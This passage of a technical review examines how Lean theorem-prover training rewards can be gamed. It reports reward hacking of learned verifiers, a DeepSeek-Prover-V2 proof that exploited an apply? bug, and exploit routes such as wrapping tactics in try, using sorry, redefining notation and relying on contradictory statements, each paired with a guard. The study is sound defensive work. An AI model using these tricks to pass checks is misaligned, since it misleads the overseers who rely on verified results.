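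These numbers leave out the KL penalty, and the push is small and unlikely to cause a collapse. Outcome-only training with the same loss also penalizes long failures less per token. Ji and colleagues found that averaging the loss over each response made their training collapse, but they attribute this to a weaker signal from long responses, not to padding.

Kim and Yun found that average response length stayed about the same throughout training with the outcome reward, the tactic scores or both, and they conclude that the gains did not come from "trivial lengthening". This makes widespread padding unlikely. Failed proofs could still have grown longer while successful ones grew shorter, and the paper does not report the length of failed proofs or the number of tactics before the first error.

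One of the printed failures does resemble padding. In an olympiad problem about an unknown function, the trained model applied the given equation to nine pairs of small numbers and simplified the results. It then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers, which could not handle the goal. Kim and Yun acknowledge that their method does not recognise the earlier steps as unproductive and say it leaves them unpenalised, but by their own values each of the 14 tactics before `omega` would score −0.05. Trying small values is a normal way to start on such a problem, so this proof is not evidence that the reward taught the model to pad.

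The starting model already wrote harmless but unnecessary tactics. One of its printed proofs closes every goal, then ends with an instruction, repeated nine times, to apply `assumption` to all remaining goals. The trained model's proof of the same theorem has no such ending. One pair of proofs is little evidence of a trend, but it shows that a policy would not have to discover padding by chance.

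Running out of time may be an easier way to avoid the penalty. Lean had 15 seconds to check each proof, and a proof that took longer got zero for both the outcome and its tactics. In a group of failures, zero is better than −0.05 or −0.1, so a tactic that runs past the limit would be penalized less than one that fails at once. CodeRL avoids this by treating a timeout as a crash. Kim and Yun compared time limits between 5 and 30 seconds and suggest that shorter limits encourage concise proofs. They do not report how many proofs timed out, so it is unclear whether the model ever avoided penalties this way.

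### The potential-based argument

Kim and Yun motivate their scores theoretically with potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues proved does not change the optimal policy. They argue that the ideal potential would be the probability that the model can still complete the proof. They assume that this probability rises with every error-free tactic and drops to zero at the first error.

The second half of this assumption is reasonable for a model that cannot go back and edit, but the first half is not true in general. The tactic `exfalso` replaces the current goal with `False`, so the rest of the proof must derive a contradiction from the assumptions. Lean would accept this step in `swap_sides`, but the proof could no longer be completed, because the assumption m = n contains no contradiction. Copying an assumption is harmless but leaves the theorem as hard to prove as before. Both steps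 would count as progress in their model.

Their second argument is that the scores of any one proof can be written as differences in some potential. They construct this potential by setting it to zero at the end of the proof and working backwards. This works for every list of scores, including one that rewards a model for breaking a program and then repairing it, so the argument doesn't show whether a reward is safe.

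The theorem requires one potential for all proofs, but these scores require two different values for the empty proof. If the model writes only `exact h`, the score is −0.1, so the empty proof's potential must be 0.1. If it copies the assumption first, the scores add up to −0.15, so that potential must be 0.15. A tactic's score also depends on whether the rest of the proof succeeds, which no function of the text so far can capture.

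Kim and Yun say they use the argument only to explain their design and do not claim a guarantee. The argument explains why an error should score lower than an error-free step, but it gives no protection against padding.

### Predicting Lean's answer

Because checking proofs is slow, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (October 2026), trained models to predict the messages Lean would return for a proof. In their setup, Lean took about 420 seconds to check the 1,024 proofs in one training step, which was 40% of the step's total time.

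They trained three predictors on 4.84 million programs that Lean had already checked. Two of them, ModernBERT with 395 million parameters and a larger model with 8 billion, only classify proofs as valid or invalid. The third, with 4 billion parameters, copies the proof and inserts the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would output. If it inserts an error message, the proof counts as invalid. The best practical combination, which they call a cascade, accepts a proof only if both the 8-billion-parameter classifier and the message predictor accept it.

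On 68,932 proofs from three public provers, the cascade agreed with Lean 87.8% of the time. The message predictor alone reached 85.1%, the large judge 75.2% and ModernBERT 58.6%. The predictor is better at recognising valid proofs than at finding mistakes. In a sample of 1,002 invalid proofs, it accepted 260 because it predicted no errors.

For training, Milikic and colleagues ran Lean and the cascade at the same time. When the cascade finished, after about 90 seconds, they kept the answers Lean had already given, about 43% of the total, and used predictions for the rest. This shortened each training step by 31%. The reward still depended on pass/fail verdicts, with small deductions for faults such as malformed output. The predicted messages were used only to reach a verdict, and the model earned no partial credit for a less serious error.

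The next table compares the rewards on all 488 MiniF2F problems after one pass through the training data. Lean itself checked these final results. The last column shows how often each predictor accepted invalid proofs early in training and after the runs continued to step 250.

| Source of the reward | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 32 attempts | Invalid proofs accepted, step 25 → 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
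| No reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | – |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | – |
| Lean and cascade | 62.2% | 72.4% | 17.8% → 28.9% |
| Lean and large judge | 57.6% | 70.3% | 37.0% → 74.1% |
| Lean and ModernBERT | 48.4% | 63.1% | 87.6% → 99.6% |
| Cascade without Lean | 59.0% | 70.7% | Not reported |

Training with the cascade worked as well as training with Lean alone, and a second run confirmed this. It also worked better than shortening Lean's time limit. One reason may be that short limits leave some correct proofs unrewarded. When Milikic and colleagues gave 870 timed-out proofs up to ten minutes each, Lean finished checking 797, and 58% of those were valid.

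All three predictors accepted more invalid proofs as training went on. Some of this increase could happen without gaming, since a better prover makes mistakes that are harder to spot. Milikic and colleagues consider the results for the two weaker predictors consistent with reward hacking, but they do not describe what the accepted proofs had in common.

The ModernBERT run is the most convincing case because the prover ended up worse than it started. This predictor's accuracy on the prover's own attempts fell from 58.2% at step 25 to 29.0% at step 125. If it accepted nearly all the valid proofs, these figures imply that the share of valid attempts fell from about 52% to 29%. The predictor was accepting almost everything by then. If the prover had only become too advanced for the predictor to judge, it would have kept improving under Lean's own check.

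The cascade is more accurate than CodeRL's critic, but its mistakes are more dangerous. The critic changed only the size of an update, while the tests set its direction. The cascade's prediction determines the reward itself whenever Lean has not finished checking a proof. If the cascade's error rate was the same for those proofs as for the others, about one in ten invalid proofs were rewarded as valid at step 25, and about one in six at step 250.

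How the two systems sampled also matters. CodeRL trained on programs written in advance, so its policy could not search for the critic's errors. Milikic and colleagues sampled new proofs at every step but kept the predictor fixed, which gave the policy repeated chances to find the predictor's errors and be rewarded for them. The checks Lean completed reduced the harm. With the same cascade but no Lean, the prover solved 59.0% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 62.2% with Lean. Milikic and colleagues suggest retraining the predictor between training cycles on Lean's new verdicts, which might correct the errors the policy has learned to exploit, but they have not tested this.

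## Which gaming behaviours carry over to provers

Lean's kernel blocks most false passes but does not rank failed proofs, so behaviours that exploit partial credit should carry over to provers more easily than behaviours that fool the tests. The table's partial-credit column assumes a reward that ranks failed proofs by their errors, which hardly any current prover uses.

| Behaviour | Evidence in code | Lean counterpart | Can it win full reward? | Can it win partial credit? | Guard |
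|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the hard part | Observed in GenProg's patches and *Agnostics*' empty programs | `sorry` in place of a proof | Only if the checker misses the `sorry` | Yes, if fewer errors score higher | Reject `sorry` and the axiom behind it |
| Hiding a failure | Predicted for CodeRL; MiMo's audits found swallowed exceptions | `try` around a failing tactic | No, the goal stays open | Yes, if errors merge or count as milder | Give every failed proof the same score |
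| Falling back on something else | Observed in Kevin | `first` or `try` ending in `apply?` | Only through a fault in the checking software | Yes, like `sorry` | Inspect the axioms |
| Hard-coding answers | Observed in *Agnostics* and the pytest experiment | None; altered or faulty statements come closest | Yes, if the statement is wrong | No | Compare and review statements |
| Interfering with the tests | Observed in the pytest experiment | Redefined notation or commands | Yes | Not needed | Recheck the finished proof separately |
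| Breaking and repairing | Predicted for RLAssist without its rejection rule | Adding an error in one turn and removing it in the next | No | Yes, if each removal earns a reward | Charge as much for adding an error as removal pays |
| Copying a known solution | Observed in CodeWorld and MiMo | Citing a library theorem with the same content | Yes, with a valid proof | Not needed | Limit what the proof may import |

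Copying is less of a problem in Lean than in software projects. A proof that cites an existing theorem is valid, and mathematicians routinely write such proofs. Citing the theorem is cheating only if the task was to find a proof independently.

### How Lean continues after an error

A failed tactic normally ends the block it belongs to, so the tactics after it do not run and cannot produce errors. The Lean Language Reference compares the failure to an exception, which propagates outward until something handles it.

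`try` and `first` handle a failure silently. If the tactic `t` fails, `try t` still succeeds, and `first | t | u` moves on to `u`. If the goal is still open when the block ends, the failure still leads to an error, but Lean reports it in a different place and as `unsolved goals`.

Other constructs report the failure and continue. If the tactic inside a `case` block fails, Lean fills the goal with `sorry` and moves on to the next tactic. Lean's API documentation describes a function that does this as "log the error and admit". Current versions treat `have` the same way, though the manual's entry for it does not mention this. A `have` states an intermediate result, which can have its own `by` block. If that block fails, Lean reports the error and still lets later tactics use the result. A proof with several intermediate results can therefore produce several errors, while a proof without them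 stops at the first error.

Lean switches this recovery off inside `first`, because otherwise an alternative that had only filled its goal with `sorry` would count as a success. The same rule applies to `try t`, which is shorthand for `first | t | skip`, where `skip` does nothing.

### Four attempts at one theorem

Suppose a prover has to show that 2(a + b + c) ≤ ab + bc + ca for natural numbers that are all at least 2. Since a is at least 2, ab is at least 2b. In the same way, bc is at least 2c and ca is at least 2a, and adding the three inequalities gives the result. The first attempt follows this plan:

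```lean
theorem sum_le (a b c : Nat) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) (hc : 2 ≤ c) :
    2 * (a + b + c) ≤ a * b + b * c + c * a := by
  have h1 : 2 * b ≤ a * b := by omega
  have h2 : 2 * c ≤ b * c := by omega
  have h3 : 2 * a ≤ c * a := by omega
  omega
```

`omega`, the tactic for linear arithmetic, treats a product such as `a * b` as an unknown number, so it fails on all three intermediate results. It works on the last line, which only adds them up. Replacing the first `by omega` with `Nat.mul_le_mul_right b ha` from Lean's library, and the next two with the matching versions, completes the proof.

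The second attempt consists of `omega` alone, which fails at once. The third puts `try` in front of every line of the first:

```lean
  try have h1 : 2 * b ≤ a * b := by omega
  try have h2 : 2 * c ≤ b * c := by omega
  try have h3 : 2 * a ≤ c * a := by omega
  try omega
```

Each `have` now fails silently and adds no hypothesis, so the last `omega` fails silently too. Lean reports a single error, `unsolved goals`. The fourth attempt is just `sorry`.

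The next table shows two rewards for each attempt. The first is minus the number of errors. The second adapts CodeRL's scale to Lean: −1 if the text does not parse, −0.6 if a tactic fails with an error, −0.3 if every tactic runs but the proof is incomplete, and +1 for a complete proof.

| Attempt | Errors | Error-count reward | Four-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three intermediate results | 3 | −3 | −0.6 |
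| `omega` alone | 1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Three intermediate results with `try` | 1 | −1 | −0.3 |
| `sorry` | 0, with a warning | 0 | −0.3, or +1 if the program ignores warnings |

The error count gives the lowest score to the attempt that is closest to a proof. It gives `sorry` the same score as a correct proof, so `sorry` is a false pass under this reward. If the four attempts formed a group, their group-relative advantages, in table order, would be −1.61, +0.23, +0.23 and +1.15 under the error count, and −1, −1, +1 and +1 under the four levels with a check for `sorry`. Both rewards would make the first attempt less likely. A pass/fail reward that rejects `sorry` would give all four attempts zero, so the group would have no effect on training.

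The `try` version scores better than the first attempt although the mathematics is the same, and its one message no longer shows which steps failed. As with a blanket exception handler in Python, the policy loses nothing by adding `try`. If `try` instead goes inside each of the three `have` steps, as in `have h1 : 2 * b ≤ a * b := by try omega`, each block ends with its own unsolved goal. The attempt still has three errors, but they now count as −0.3 on the four-level scale.

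Kim and Yun's tactic scores point in the same direction but are much smaller. In the first attempt, the first error is in `h1`, so every tactic from there on scores −0.1, including the final `omega`, which works. If their program attached the `unsolved goals` message to the block rather than to a tactic, every tactic in the `try` version would score only −0.05.

These rankings are calculations from the rules. None of the provers discussed so far trained with an error count or with CodeRL's levels.

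### Whether error types measure progress

A reward that scored each type of error message differently would still give many different failed proofs the same score, because they produce the same message. Li and colleagues found this overlap when they counted provers' error messages. For a Kimina prover on PutnamBench, five messages made up 55% of the total. The most common were a general report that a tactic had failed (16.8%), the failure of `omega` (13.5%) and unsolved goals (11.3%). Li and colleagues use the overlap to teach a model repairs that work for many proofs, but it is a drawback in a reward. In the example, the first attempt and `omega` alone would get the same score, because both fail with `omega`'s message.

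The number of mistakes is also a poor guide to how hard a proof is to repair. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,125 faulty proofs by altering 39,492 correct ones. They swapped a cited theorem for a similar one, replaced one to three tactics, or had a language model rewrite either a single line or everything after a certain line. They then trained models on the faulty proofs with their error messages and correct versions.

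The best model, a Goedel prover with 8 billion parameters, repaired 41.7% of the proofs with swapped tactics in one try. It repaired only 18.5% of those with one rewritten line, even though the fault was confined to that line. These rates measure difficulty for one model, but the correct version of each proof is known.

Wang and colleagues also note that a wrongly cited theorem may cause an error only much later in the proof. Kim and Yun's reward would then give the faulty tactic the milder score, because it comes before the first reported error. RLTF's line penalty has the same problem in Python.

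Failed proofs differ in how close they are to success. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) took ten failed proofs of one theorem and tried to repair each five times, with up to 32 rounds per try. Four of the proofs usually needed only a few rounds, while two rarely led to a correct proof. The choice of starting proof affected the outcome more than chance variation between tries did.

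A good measure of progress would be useful, but the error count is probably not one, because a revision may remove one error and add another. Liu and colleagues instead have a language model compare the old and new versions, together with their errors, and keep the more promising one. On theorems from seven Lean projects, their system's solve rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the average for its two underlying models with 32 attempts each, and it made 21.9% fewer model calls. Some of this gain comes from combining two models and restarting when progress stalls. The comparing model only guides a search, and if it were used as a training reward, it could be exploited in the same way as the predictors of Lean's verdicts.

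### Proofs that Lean only appeared to accept

A published prover got credit for theorems it had not proved because its proofs contained a disguised `sorry`. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes provers with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained with a pass/fail reward and tested with Lean 4.9.0. When both models wrote proofs without reasoning first, with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the smaller one solved 23 PutnamBench problems and the larger one 16. The smaller model solved 13 problems that the larger one had not. The paper presented this as a skill discovered by reinforcement learning and noted that the smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which turns the size of a set into a natural number.

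Jiang (2025) opened a discussion titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on the Lean community's forum to discuss the results. A reader soon pointed out that both proofs printed as examples used `apply?`. This tactic searches the library for lemmas that fit the goal and is meant for people still working on a proof. If it finds no lemma that closes the goal, it lists suggestions and fills the goal with `sorry`.

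Lean normally gives a warning in this case. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the missing warning to a fault in Lean. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reduced the fault to three lines:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

`False` is a statement with no proof, yet Lean 4.9.0 processed this text without an error or a warning. The second line leaves open a universe level, a number that Lean uses to rank types. `Cardinal.toNat` has the same effect. Zhu explains what happens next:

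1. `apply?` fills the goal with a "synthetic" `sorry`, a kind that Lean's code should create only after reporting an error. `apply?` reports none.
2. Lean notices the open universe level and raises an error. It suppresses the message because the message contains a synthetic `sorry`, which normally means that the user already knows about the problem.
3. The error still stops Lean before it adds the theorem to its environment, the collection of accepted definitions and theorems. The warning about `sorry` would have come at that step.

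The kernel therefore never accepted a false theorem, and no later proof could use `f`. Morrison called it a user interface bug and said that any AI pipeline should check that the theorem is in the environment. Lean 4.13.0 fixed this example, and Zhu's report of a related one led to a further fix in version 4.20.0.

*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) lists which checks would have caught the false proofs. Building the project would have missed them. So would `lean4checker`, which rechecks finished proofs with the kernel, because there was no finished proof to recheck. `#print axioms` would have caught them by accident, because it would have reported an error that the theorem did not exist.

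*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) counts at least three affected proofs, one on miniF2F and two by the smaller model on PutnamBench. Participants in Jiang's thread rechecked the 439 published miniF2F proofs and found only one false. The maintainer of PutnamBench checked the 49 proofs the DeepSeek team had submitted, and all passed. The bug therefore invalidated the claim about the smaller model's new skill but not the main results. According to the thread, a revised version of the DeepSeek paper acknowledges that this model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems.

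*LeanTree* suggests that the smaller model learned the exploit through reinforcement learning. This has some support, because Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, had not seen `apply?` in any of that prover's proofs, although its checker also relied on Lean's messages. But the exploit appeared when the model wrote proofs without reasoning first, a mode that Ren and colleagues trained by expert iteration, in which proofs that pass the check become training examples for the next round. A false proof could have spread that way before reinforcement learning began. Either method would favour the exploit, and there are no published counts from different stages of training to show which one produced it.

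*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) found a closer match to Kevin's fallback. On another PutnamBench problem, the same 7-billion-parameter model wrote a series of `try` blocks ending in `apply?`, in case `omega` and `simp_all` failed. The proof compiled and passed a search for the word `sorry`, but an axiom check found the placeholder. Without the `apply?` branch, the proof did not compile. The paper attributes this to the same Lean fault. In Morrison's example, however, the theorem never reaches the environment and has no axioms to list, so this case may involve a different gap.

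Kevin's PyTorch fallback computed the right answer, while `apply?` left the theorem unproved. Falling back on another tactic is not cheating in Lean, because if `first | omega | simp_all` closes the goal, the proof is valid whichever tactic closed it.

A later audit, *ProofGate* (2026), found no such proofs among 635 published miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a Kimina prover. It found no `sorry` and no extra axioms, apart from those that express trust in Lean's compiler. The audit covered 438 DeepSeek proofs, one fewer than the original download contained, presumably because the company had withdrawn the false one.

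Trusting the compiler is a separate risk. The tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code, so a bug in the compiler could let a false statement pass. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends `comparator`, which rejects `native_decide`, and advises using the strictest available check both during training and for final results.

### Altered and faulty statements

A policy can't prove a general theorem with stored answers, and if a theorem covers only finitely many cases, a proof that checks each one is legitimate. But a policy can change what the theorem means. In Jiang's thread, one user redefined the notation `Real.sqrt` as a function that returns its input unchanged, and Lean then accepted a one-word proof that 2 = √2. SafeVerify, a tool that compares a finished proof with a trusted copy of the theorem, rejected it because the submitted statement was now "2 =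 id 2". According to its page on Reservoir, SafeVerify also replays the proof in the kernel. Lean's own leaderboard for AI provers uses `comparator` for the same purpose. LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers had to deal with this kind of false pass because the model edited the text around its theorems during training.

None of these tools can help when the original statement is wrong. The maintainer found that two of the 49 PutnamBench problems DeepSeek's larger model had solved were much easier in Lean than intended, and the total fell to 47 once the statements were corrected. The revised DeepSeek paper also gives an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, in which the assumptions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the model could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics.

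In all these cases the proof is correct but the statement is flawed. A policy that learns to look for contradictory assumptions would earn the full reward on every problem that has them. Rute recommends searching a benchmark for such problems with a strong prover before others use it. The same search would make sense for training sets, especially those translated by a program from ordinary mathematical language.

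### Which guards transfer

A KL penalty is as weak for proofs as it is for programs against anything the starting model already writes often. Ren and colleagues' training examples contain proof plans in which `sorry` stands in for every intermediate result, and their printed proofs routinely use `try`. Suppose the starting model answers with a bare `sorry` one time in ten. A trained model that always did so would have a KL divergence of 2.3 from it. At Kim and Yun's coefficient of 0.04, the penalty would be 0.09, which is smaller than the gap of at least 0.3 between neighbouring failure levels on CodeRL's reward scale.

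Rejecting proofs that use `sorry` is more effective than any comparable rule for Python, where nothing marks a function as a stub. The check must inspect the axioms a proof depends on instead of searching for the word, and confirm that the theorem exists and still has its original statement.

Giving `sorry` the lowest score removes the incentive to write it but not the incentive to avoid work. A proof consisting only of `skip` contains no `sorry` and produces one unsolved-goal error. It would score −1 under the error count and −0.3 on the four-level scale, both better than the honest attempt. A designer could also ban `skip`, but a proof consisting only of `omega`, which can't be banned, would still score better than the honest attempt under the error count.

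PPOCoder's guard, which rewards similarity to a reference solution, is hard to transfer to provers because the theorems that most need partial credit usually have no reference proof. RLAssist's rule against adding errors would even do harm, because it would reject the most useful step a prover could take. Going from `omega` alone to the plan with three intermediate results raises the error count from one to three.

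Banning `try` and `first`, like the ban on `try` and `except` for Kevin, would exclude many valid proofs. Banning `apply?` is much less restrictive, because a finished proof can cite the lemma that the search found. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` by default.

### Grading or pass/fail

The argument for graded rewards is that pass/fail rewards give no signal on problems the policy never solves. Ren and colleagues, like other developers, left these problems out of training. Liu and colleagues' repair experiment suggests that failed attempts at such problems differ in meaningful ways, which a pass/fail reward does not measure.

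So far, Kim and Yun's tactic scores have shown small measured benefits, and plain pass-rate rewards in code have shown none. These results have to be weighed against the incentives in the four-attempt example, where a reward based on errors favours `sorry`, `try` or an undivided proof.

A pass/fail reward removes those incentives but does not prevent all gaming. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used the `apply?` fault under a pass/fail reward, and in one of its training groups of 32 proofs, a single false pass among 31 failures would have had an advantage of about 5.6. Both kinds of reward therefore need a strict check. Such a check is also simpler to design, because it only has to determine whether each proof passes.

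Splitting hard theorems into smaller ones and judging each by pass/fail gives a denser signal without ranking errors. Ren and colleagues had a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, write a plan for each difficult theorem. They turned the plan's intermediate results into separate theorems and added them to the training problems. For some theorems, a 7-billion-parameter prover could prove all the parts but not the whole theorem in one piece. They combined the proofs of those parts into hundreds of complete proofs, which they used as training examples. Together, the planner and the small prover solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems, almost as many as the finished 671-billion-parameter model.

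This method would turn `h1`, `h2` and `h3` in the theorem about a, b and c into three short theorems. `omega` would fail on each, the library lemma would earn the full reward, and `try` would gain nothing. The policy could not collect extra reward by inventing trivial steps either, because a different model chooses the steps. The method depends on that model planning well, since a false intermediate result can never be proved and a badly chosen one may be as hard to prove as the original theorem. Ren and colleagues did not compare the method with a graded reward, so the case for preferring it to grading still rests on reasoning about incentives.
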